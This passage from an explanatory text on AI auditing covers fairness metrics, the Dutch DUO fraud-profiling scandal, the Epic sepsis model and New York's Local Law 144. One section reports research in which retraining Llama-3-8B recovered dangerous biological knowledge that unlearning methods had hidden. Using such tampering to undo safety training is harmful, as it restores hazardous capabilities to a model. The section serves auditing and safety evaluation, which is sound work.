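Black-box access is not enough for any of these, because the auditor would have only made-up applicants to compare. Such access is enough for the name-swap test, which checks individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. An auditor who has the retail chain's log of decisions and a record of applicants' sex can calculate the impact ratio without using the model.

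Auditors should ask for the formula of a fairness measure as well as its name. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) treats demographic parity and statistical parity as the same measure in its introduction, but later describes them as two measures that a model is very unlikely to satisfy together. Many of the 26 software practitioners interviewed for the paper found fairness definitions unclear and put deadlines and model performance first, so an auditor may well find that the developer never chose a measure.

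### How many applicants the comparison needs

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and recruiters read the 700 highest-scoring applications, 400 from men and 300 from women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

If the auditor wants to know whether the model would also favour men among future applicants, the calculation has to allow for chance. For two groups of n people with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin on the gap is about

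1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 1,000 people per group, the margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true gap is probably between 6 and 14 points. With 100 people per group, the margin is about 13 points and the range is −3 to 23, so the auditor can't rule out a gap of zero.

Showing that a model breaks the four-fifths rule takes even more data. With 1,000 people per group, the 95% range for the impact ratio is roughly 0.66 to 0.85. The auditor can be confident that the model selects women less often, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. Establishing that would take about 3,500 people per group at these selection rates.

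Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. As with a legal presumption, whoever wants to overturn the starting assumption has to supply the evidence. With only 100 people per group, the starting assumption decides the result. The range for the ratio is then about 0.51 to 1.10, which is too wide for a regulator to prove that the model disadvantages women or for the developer to prove that it meets the four-fifths rule.

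### Equal selection rates, unequal errors

Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 men and 500 of the 1,000 women would do well in the job. Two models each select 350 men and 350 women, so both have an impact ratio of 1.

| | Selected, of 1,000 | Selected, of the 500 who would do well | Selected, of the 500 who would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, men | 350 | 280 (56%) | 70 |
| Model A, women | 350 | 280 (56%) | 70 |
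| Model B, men | 350 | 300 (60%) | 50 |
| Model B, women | 350 | 200 (40%) | 150 |

Model A satisfies equality of opportunity. Model B rejects 60% of the good female applicants but only 40% of the good male ones. Perhaps its training data included few women, so the model learned little about which women do well. An auditor without outcome data would see no difference between the two models.

The measures can also conflict. If 600 of the men and 400 of the women would do well, a model that selected exactly those 1,000 people would satisfy equality of opportunity, but its impact ratio would be 0.67.

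Auditors often lack data on true outcomes. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines a system that scored students for possible grant fraud. The auditors had true outcomes for only 3,179 of 298,882 students, about 1%, so they measured statistical parity instead. Officials had reviewed those students' cases by hand, and those students may have differed from the rest.

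### When group labels are missing

The GDPR restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but protects data on sex and age less strictly. An auditor in Europe is therefore more likely to have the data to compare men with women than to compare ethnic groups.

Auditors can ask people their ethnicity, but some will decline, and those who answer may not be typical. Auditors can also infer ethnicity from a proxy such as a surname or neighbourhood, but errors in the inference can change the audit's result. Suppose that two ethnic groups of equal size have selection rates of 40% and 30%, and that the auditor's method assigns 20% of each group to the other. The measured rate for the first group is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 38%, and for the second it is 32%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so a model that fails the four-fifths rule appears to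 pass, and collecting more applications would not correct the error.

The calculation assumes that the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to the scores. If the model marks down foreign-sounding names, a surname method would exaggerate the gap instead. Minority applicants with majority-sounding names would escape the penalty, and the auditor would count them in the majority.

Two other approaches are to have a statistics agency match the records with data it already holds, and to search for disadvantaged groups without labels. Auditors and researchers tried both on the student-grant system.

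### The DUO fraud checks

DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used fixed rules, with no machine learning, to give each of these students a risk score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance to their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those registered near their parents scored higher. Staff then reviewed the list and chose whom to visit at home. If DUO concluded that a student did not live at the registered address, the student had to repay the extra money and pay a fine, which could come to more than €10,000, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

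Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023 without access to the system. They approached 70 lawyers, and 32 of them shared information about 376 court cases. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023), the lawyers said 367 of the students had a migrant background. The figure was a good reason to investigate, but it covered only students who had gone to court and did not show how DUO had selected them.

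The inputs to DUO's algorithm were proxies for origin. In 2014, 63% of grant recipients on the lowest-level vocational courses had a non-European migration background (they or a parent were born outside Europe), compared with 13% of those at university. Cursor's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused* reports that DUO at first replied that origin played no role because the algorithm did not contain that information.

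DUO commissioned an audit from the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, which published its first results as *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), or "Preventing bias". The auditors had access to the scoring rules, student records and internal documents, and held workshops with staff. The three criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court rulings, but the auditors found no sign that politicians, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about the risk of bias. In 2019 DUO checked the score for direct discrimination and concluded that there was none. It apparently did not consider indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a disadvantage.

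Even with all this access, the auditors could not measure bias by migration background because they had no data on it. The accountancy firm PwC, working for the education ministry, used neighbourhood statistics instead. It concluded that it was plausible that DUO had checked people from neighbourhoods with many migrants more often than their risk scores justified. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024.

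Direct evidence came two months later. DUO sent its records to Statistics Netherlands, which matched them with countries of birth and returned counts, rounded to the nearest ten, for 1,401 groups of students, so the auditors did not need to see any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin.

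| How many times as likely | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| To get a high risk score | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| To be on the list of students staff chose to check | 6.2 | 3.6 |

In 2014 they were also 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse. The counts covered every recipient on a given date, so the auditors did not need margins of error for these comparisons.

The 2019 figures show how much an audit's scope can matter. An auditor who examined only the scores would have found that students with a non-European background were slightly less likely to be in the high-risk categories. One reason is that many students born outside Europe had parents with no known address, so DUO classed their risk as "unknown". The disparity arose when staff chose whom to check. The auditors found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials, but suggested that working instructions, such as not visiting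 student housing, could have contributed to it.

The new figures suggested to the ministry that the bias was even stronger than PwC's research had indicated, although the two methods are not directly comparable. A stronger result would be expected if neighbourhoods are an imprecise proxy for origin.

The auditors still could not establish whether the groups misused the grant at different rates. The published figures for 2014 imply that home visits found misuse in about 60% of cases involving students with a non-European background and 17% of other cases. Visiting one group more often would not by itself cause such a difference. But staff may have chosen students from the two groups on different grounds, and the auditors could not examine whether the visits were biased. Random selection avoids the first problem, but the random checks of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017 found only about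 25 cases of misuse in total.

Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, tested whether software could have found the disparity without data on origin. Their program starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the chosen measure varies most. It then checks the differences between clusters on the 20% of records it held back. For 2014 it produced three clusters, in which 3%, 19% and 50% of students had high risk scores. Based on official statistics, an estimated 10%, 17% and 41% of students in these clusters had a non-European background.

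The match is less impressive than it looks because the program grouped students by the same three characteristics that determined their scores, so it was almost bound to find clusters with different scores. The program also could not reveal who was in the clusters, so the researchers needed the official statistics to connect them with origin. They describe the tool as a starting point for assessment by human experts.

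In October 2024 a court threw out the evidence against one student because DUO had obtained it through discriminatory selection. The minister then decided to reverse all the fines and repayments imposed between 2012 and June 2023, for about 10,000 students, at a cost of more than €47 million plus administration. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) acknowledges that some of the money will go to students who deliberately abused the grant. In April 2026 the state also accepted liability for damages. It plans to offer €500 to students who had only a visit and €2,000 plus interest to those it penalised, at an expected cost of about €80 million, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026).

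### Whether to use the system at all

Some critics object that fairness measures don't address whether an organisation should use the system at all. Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services. The commission recommended checking people at random or checking everyone. It had also found that DUO did not sufficiently investigate alternatives to its algorithm, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

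None of the three measures would have detected that failure. Even if DUO had visited every ethnic group at the same rate, it would still have scored students on their age and type of education, and the random samples gave too little evidence that either factor predicted misuse. A measure also covers only the groups an auditor thinks to compare. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* concludes that DUO's system discriminated by race and also by socio-economic status, which an auditor cannot detect from figures on migration background.

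Defenders of measurement don't claim that it settles the matter. Under EU law, a practice that disadvantages one group can still be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A measured disparity shows that the practice needs such a justification. Without the figures from Statistics Netherlands, DUO's claim that origin played no role would have been much harder to refute.

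Measurement also shows how many more visits the alternatives would require. In 2014 DUO's targeted checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random checks. If those findings were correct, inspectors choosing at random would have to visit about 28 students to find one case of misuse, instead of two or three. The commission responds that random checks are easier to explain and lower the risk of having to pay for another scandal. If the government does use profiling, the commission wants it to show first that this is necessary and proportionate, and to test the system for discriminatory effects.

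DUO switched to random checks after the scandal and is developing a new selection system. The minister has promised an independent review of the system before DUO uses it. If DUO keeps the results of enough random checks, the reviewers will have the unbiased outcome data that earlier auditors lacked.

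## Robustness and quality questions and the access they need

A system has high quality if it does its job well on the kind of data its developer meant it for. It is robust if it still does its job when inputs or conditions change, or when someone tries to make it fail. An auditor could check the quality of the applicant-ranking model by comparing past scores with how well those applicants later did in the job. To check its robustness, the auditor could test whether the model still ranks applicants well when CVs arrive in an unfamiliar layout, or when applicants write them to fool the software.

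To measure quality, an auditor needs data on real outcomes and some knowledge of how the developer built and tested the model. The access needed to assess robustness depends on whether the auditor wants to know how often the system fails in ordinary use or how badly it could fail.

### How the two themes overlap

Akula and Garibay discuss accuracy, reliability, tampering with training data, and backups under a single heading, "robustness and performance". Of the five questions that Sewandono drew from their paper and labelled "robustness", three are also labelled "quality".

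| Subject of the question | Labels | Access level in Akula and Garibay's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Response to made-up inputs | Robustness | 2 (model access) |
| Overall performance | Robustness, quality | 4 (outcome access) |
| Performance over a range of inputs and outputs | Robustness, quality | 4 (outcome access) |
| Consistency under small changes | Robustness | 5 (parameter control) |
| Stress testing | Robustness, quality | 6 (learning objective) |

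The level assigned to a test is partly a matter of choice. Akula and Garibay place tests of small changes at Level 5, where the auditor can adjust the model, but they also mention a version at Level 3, where the auditor makes up data that resemble the real inputs. Anyone who can submit applications can also test a small change by altering one word and submitting them again.

Although the two themes overlap, it would be a mistake for an auditor to use one accuracy figure to answer questions on both, because a model that is 90% accurate on complete, neatly formatted CVs may do much worse on scanned ones.

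Lists of robustness requirements also include quality. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) compiles 44 requirements for robustness audit frameworks. One is to check the test data for errors, gaps and leakage, which a quality auditor would also want to know about.

### Tests on data the model has not seen

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Developers therefore hold some examples back and test the model on those. The test result is a reliable indicator of performance in use only if the test examples are independent of the training data and resemble the cases the model will later handle.

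Test contamination occurs when test examples, or close copies of them, are also in the training data. Suppose the developer tests the ranking model on 1,000 past applications, and 300 of them are also in the training data because the same people applied twice. The model correctly predicts who did well in the job for all 300, but for only 70% of the other 700. It gets 300 + 490 = 790 right, so the developer reports 79% accuracy. An auditor who reruns the test will also get 79%, although the model will be right about only 70% of new applicants. Language models are especially prone to this because developers train them on huge amounts of web text, which can include published test questions and their answers.

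Target leakage occurs when an input contains information about the outcome that nobody would have at the time of the prediction. Suppose the developer trains a model to predict whom the retail chain will hire, and the chain asks for references only after deciding to make an offer. In the old records, nearly every applicant with references was hired. The model learns to predict hiring from the presence of references and scores very well on the test data, which have the same flaw. New applications don't have references yet, so the model lacks its most useful input.

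In both cases the auditor sees a high score that a good model could also have produced. The auditor has to compare the test data with the training data to find contamination directly, and needs a list of the model's inputs and when each one enters the record to find leakage. This is outside-the-box access, and Casper and colleagues say one reason auditors need it is to avoid contamination. The Netherlands Court of Audit's framework includes questions on target leakage and on whether the developer processed training and test data separately, but a developer could answer both without showing anyone the data.

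An auditor without the training data can instead test the model on people who applied after training ended. Those applications cannot have contaminated the training data, and leakage will show up as a drop in accuracy if the auditor uses each application as it stood when the model scored it. The test takes months, because the auditor has to wait to see how well new recruits do in the job. The auditor also cannot tell from a poor result alone what caused it. The test cases should be kept secret, since Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows them can adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

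### Epic's sepsis model

Outside researchers tested a widely used medical model on new data, and it performed much worse than it had in its developer's tests. The model, released in 2018 by the electronic health record company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

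Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores against 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, which they called "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported.

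The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, which summarises the study. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations, or about 70 in every 1,000. For every 1,000 hospitalisations, the model would flag about 190, including 23 of the sepsis cases, and miss the other 47.

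The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. An auditor who repeated Epic's calculation with Epic's labels might therefore have confirmed its figure. To find the problem, the auditor would have needed to know how Epic defined a case and to have medical records detailed enough to apply another definition.

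The model may also have suffered from target leakage. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) suggests that its use of antibiotics as an input contributed to its poor performance. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a high score may partly have reflected the doctors' own suspicions. The paper also lists several other outside tests that found poor performance, including a test at two county emergency departments (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

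Results also varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version in which AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It learns from each hospital's own records and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, covering 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025.

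| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in Epic's own tests | – | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

For version 2, the outsiders' figures roughly agree with the developer's. But a hospital would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia would need one of 37. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would miss more cases.

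The details of the validation matter as well. At Emory the AUC is 0.90 if each hospital stay counts once, but 0.76 if every prediction during the stay counts. On Epic's advice, the researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

Hospitals were already using the model, which creates a further difficulty. The definition of sepsis depends partly on whether staff ordered antibiotics and tests for infection. An alert could prompt staff to order them, making a false alarm more likely to be recorded as a case of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the results, though they found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years.

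None of these measurements required access to the model's weights. The researchers needed the scores, the medical records and the times of events. Each health system analysed its own patients' data so that none of it left the organisation. The researchers needed to know the model's inputs only to explain why the first version did badly. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using that version.

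### Average and worst-case failure

The poor results at Michigan could count as a failure of quality, because the model performed badly, or as a failure of robustness, because the cause may have been patients and routines that differed from those in Epic's data. Owotogbe and colleagues include such differences under non-adversarial robustness, along with noise, blurred images and worn-out sensors. They use "adversarial robustness" for resistance to deliberate attacks.

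A system can be robust to one change and not to another, so the auditor needs a specific claim to test. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a robustness claim should identify the system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. For the ranking model, the developer might claim that if one section is missing from every CV, at least 180 of the 200 highest-ranked applicants will stay in the top 200. An auditor with real applications and black-box access could test that, but the result would not show how the model handles translated CVs or applicants who try to trick it. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness from high-risk systems, which someone still has to turn into a claim with numbers.

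The average failure rate is the share of ordinary cases in which the system fails, and auditors can estimate it from a random sample. Worst-case failure is the most harmful thing any possible input could make the system do, however rare that input is. Random samples are of little use for finding it because they may not include the worst input.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 applications at random from the retail chain's files, removes a section from each, and finds that the model handles all of them acceptably. The true failure rate might still not be zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is

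(1 − *p*)^*n*

The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Rounding gives what statisticians call the rule of three:

*p* ≤ 3 / *n*

With 3,000 tests, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.1%.

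| Random tests with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If each post attracts 2,000 applications, a million uses would fill 500 posts, and 1,000 failures would mean an average of two mishandled applicants per post. That failure rate may be tolerable for a ranking model, but not for a system that controls a car. An auditor would need about three million tests without a failure to show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses.

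The calculation also requires the 3,000 applications to be a random sample of those the model will process in use, which is hard to achieve with made-up applications. Black-box access is enough to run the tests, but the auditor also needs real applications. The tests must be independent too, so 3,000 variations on 30 CVs would provide much weaker evidence. Finally, the auditor must be able to recognise a failure, which may require outcome data.

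Even a perfect sample would provide no evidence about a deliberate attacker. Suppose one application in a billion contains a combination of words that sends any candidate to the top of the ranking. 3,000 random tests would have about a 0.0003% chance of including one. But an applicant who discovers the combination can use it every time and share it with others. The failure rate among applicants who use it would be 100%, even though the auditor's 0.1% limit on the failure rate for ordinary applicants would still be correct.

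### Tests that change the model

To estimate worst-case failure, auditors must search for inputs that make the model fail, as an attacker would, but they cannot try every input. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour an auditor finds is therefore only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave.

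Access to a model's internals speeds up this search and also lets the auditor test how the model behaves after being altered. De facto white-box access is enough for this, so the auditor does not need a copy of the model. Developers often train a model not to use dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge may still be in the weights. If a slight change to the model brings the knowledge back, the training hid it without removing it, and an untried input might bring it back too. Che and colleagues compare this kind of testing to engineering, where a building has to withstand loads several times greater than expected.

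They tried both kinds of test on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used eight methods that are supposed to make a model forget biological knowledge with dangerous uses, and saved eight versions from each. They added one version that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then ran five tests that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model, and used a multiple-choice exam to measure how much of the knowledge came back. The table gives exam results for the original model and three of the methods.

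| Model | Score before the tests | After the best input test | After the best tampering test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection for unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor limited to inputs would probably have concluded that representation rerouting had worked, since the score barely rose above 26%, but tampering restored nearly all of the original performance.

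On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two tests that retrained the model recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input tests. Che and colleagues also used a secret input test from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Only team members with links to the institute knew how it worked. The retraining tests matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The retraining tests therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of how much knowledge an unfamiliar input test would recover, but for five models the estimate was too low.

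Che and colleagues then checked whether tampering results helped predict how a model would do against the most successful input test. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 using four input tests, and 0.83 using the best mix of four input and tampering tests. This raised the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest gain. The eleven tests also overlapped considerably, since three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in their results. An auditor could probably get most of the same information from a few well-chosen tests of different types.

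The meaning of a tampering result depends on who can alter the model. Anyone can change an open-weight model, so for those models the tests measure a real risk directly. Users of a closed model cannot normally reach its weights, so a score of 66% after tampering proves that the model still has the knowledge, but not that a user could extract it through prompts. A regulator that treated these as equivalent might block a model that is safe in practice, but one that ignored tampering results would be relying on nobody ever finding an input that draws the knowledge out.

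Che and colleagues also note that their findings may not apply to other models, since all the models they tested came from one small Llama model. They repeated the work on nine models, most of them trained by their developers to refuse harmful requests. Retraining again tended to succeed more often than input tests, but nine models were too few to establish whether the two kinds of result are correlated.

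The last row of the table shows why robustness should be judged together with quality. Tamper attack resistance held up best, with a score of only 36% after the strongest test, so an auditor who ran only the tampering tests would have ranked it first. But the model it produced often struggled to write fluently and scored 0.12 on a general test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original. Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable for that reason.

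### Requirements for a robustness audit

Robustness accounts for only about 4% of the questions in Sewandono's fourteen frameworks, so an auditor who relies on them gets little guidance on it. To help fill this gap, Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies, and derived 43 requirements from them. They asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate each requirement, and 81.2% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree".

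Several of the requirements concern access. An audit policy should specify which data, documents, code, logs and internal test results the auditor may see, and under what conditions the auditor gets black-box, white-box or outside-the-box access. An independent auditor should have enough access for the particular claim under audit. The requirements set no minimum level of access for any kind of claim, so a developer that offers only black-box access could meet the policy requirement by stating this in its audit policy. Whether that access is sufficient would depend on the claim. Black-box access and a sample of real applications might be enough for a claim about missing CV sections, but hardly for a claim that no applicant could ever trick the model.

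The 44th requirement came from two of the practitioners, who pointed out that auditors often cannot examine parts of a system supplied by other companies. The auditor should identify those parts, assess what would happen if they failed or changed, and state how the lack of access limits the conclusion. If the developer of the ranking model buys its CV-reading software from a supplier, the auditor may be able to test the two together but not find out how the supplier tests its updates. A new version could start misreading dates the week after the audit. Another requirement is therefore to reassess robustness whenever the data, the model or the conditions of use change.

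The high level of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people, found largely by searching GitHub for work on robustness, and 143 replied. Such people are likely to favour thorough robustness audits, and agreeing that an audit should be thorough takes no effort. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tried the 44 requirements in a real audit, so nobody knows how many an auditor could meet with the time and access that developers usually allow.

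## Who chooses the scope of an audit

No auditor has time to examine every question about privacy, fairness, robustness and quality, so somebody has to decide which ones to leave out. The auditee can do this in its contract with the auditor, lawmakers can do it for many auditees at once, or the auditor can ask the people the system affects. The choice matters because an auditor rarely finds a problem outside the scope, however good their access is.

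### Scope set by the auditee's contract

Suppose the developer of the applicant-ranking model runs its own tests first. It learns that men and women reach the top 200 at similar rates, but that the model marks down people with long gaps in their CVs, many of whom had been ill. It then hires an auditor to check only for sex bias. The auditor works honestly and finds none, and the developer advertises the model as "independently audited". The audit report is accurate, but a retail chain that sees the advertisement may well assume that the auditor also checked for disability bias.

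Critics call this kind of false assurance audit-washing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares it to greenwashing and gives an example from privacy. When US companies settle privacy cases with the Federal Trade Commission, they often have to obtain an outside assessment, which measures them against their own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, though during the same period it had lost several court rulings, some of which suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

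Hiring software provides a clearer case of narrow scope. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the interview-software company HireVue controlled the scope of an audit it commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation of only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Readers of the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The paper also criticises the pymetrics audit because the company helped to frame the questions.

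Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors are lenient with clients who choose and pay them. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund instead of by the firm they inspected. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Neither study involved AI, and both examined how auditors judged what they saw, not who set the scope. But an auditor who fears losing a client also has little reason to insist on a broader contract.

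Auditors can criticize the company that pays them and still produce an audit that is too narrow. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors' final report in 2020 called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The German Marshall Fund points out that the report covered only the United States, at a time when Facebook's record in other countries was under heavy scrutiny. In India, human rights groups accused Facebook executives of narrowing the scope of a separate assessment.

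A narrow scope is not always a sign of audit-washing. Raji and colleagues recommend precise scopes because auditors with vague instructions produce results that nobody can act on. They would replace "Is there bias?" with a more specific question, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of housing law. A narrow audit becomes misleading when the auditee picks the question because it already knows the answer, or lets readers think the audit covered more than it did.

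### What New York City's Local Law 144 requires

A law can take some of these choices away from the auditee. New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* became Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. It applies to automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must:

- hire an independent auditor to carry out a bias audit every year
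- publish a summary of the results on its website
- tell candidates that it uses the tool

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, and then calculates the impact ratios. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Comparing applicants at that median can hide a disparity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the retail chain, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92. But recruiters read only the top 200 applications, and if 130 of those come from men and 70 from women, the ratio at the real cut-off is 0.54. An auditor who treated the model as a scoring tool could follow the rules while publishing only the first ratio. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación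 and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

The law also leaves several important choices to employers.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which groups the auditor compares | The city |
| What the auditor calculates, at minimum | The city |
| Whether the law covers the tool | The employer |
| Who carries out the audit | The employer, if the auditor is independent |
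| Which past data to exclude | The employer and auditor, who must disclose it |
| What to do about a low impact ratio | The employer, which only has to publish it |

The third row has the largest effect. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law would probably cover the retail chain's model, because the chain's recruiters never read applications below the top 200. A competitor could use the same model and be exempt if it gave the score the same weight as a recruiter's own reading of each CV.

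Auditors do not have to examine age, disability or pregnancy, or whether the hiring tool predicts job performance. Cen and Alur add that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying influenced both the definition of a covered tool and the short list of protected groups. Auditees can therefore influence the scope of a legally required audit while the law is being written.

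### The data auditors receive

Local Law 144 does not give auditors any particular level of access. They normally work from historical data, meaning records of how the tool scored or selected real candidates. These can come from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use "test data", meaning any other data, including invented applicants. The employer is legally responsible for the audit, but the software vendor often has the data, and auditors have reported serious difficulty getting the data they needed.

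Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used. In at least one case, the test data was worthless as evidence of how the tool treats people, because the scores came from a random-number function in Python. Auditors could pool historical records across employers, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

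Many applicants also do not state their sex or ethnicity, and the rules forbid auditors to guess. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had missing information, and in several they outnumbered those with complete information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *a* people are known to belong to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

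*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected every one of them. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

Suppose the tool selects 350 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, and another 250 applicants did not state their sex. The published impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86. If all 250 were women, the women's true rate could range from 300 / 1,250 = 24%, if none were selected, to 550 / 1,250 = 44%, if all were. With the men's rate at 35%, the ratio would then be between 0.69 and 1.26.

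In the audits that gave enough information to calculate this, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants who did not state their group belonged to the same one, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how often the tool selected applicants who did not state their group, but the law does not require this.

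### How many employers published an audit

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. Including two audits that employers sent in afterwards, they found the following:

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
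| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

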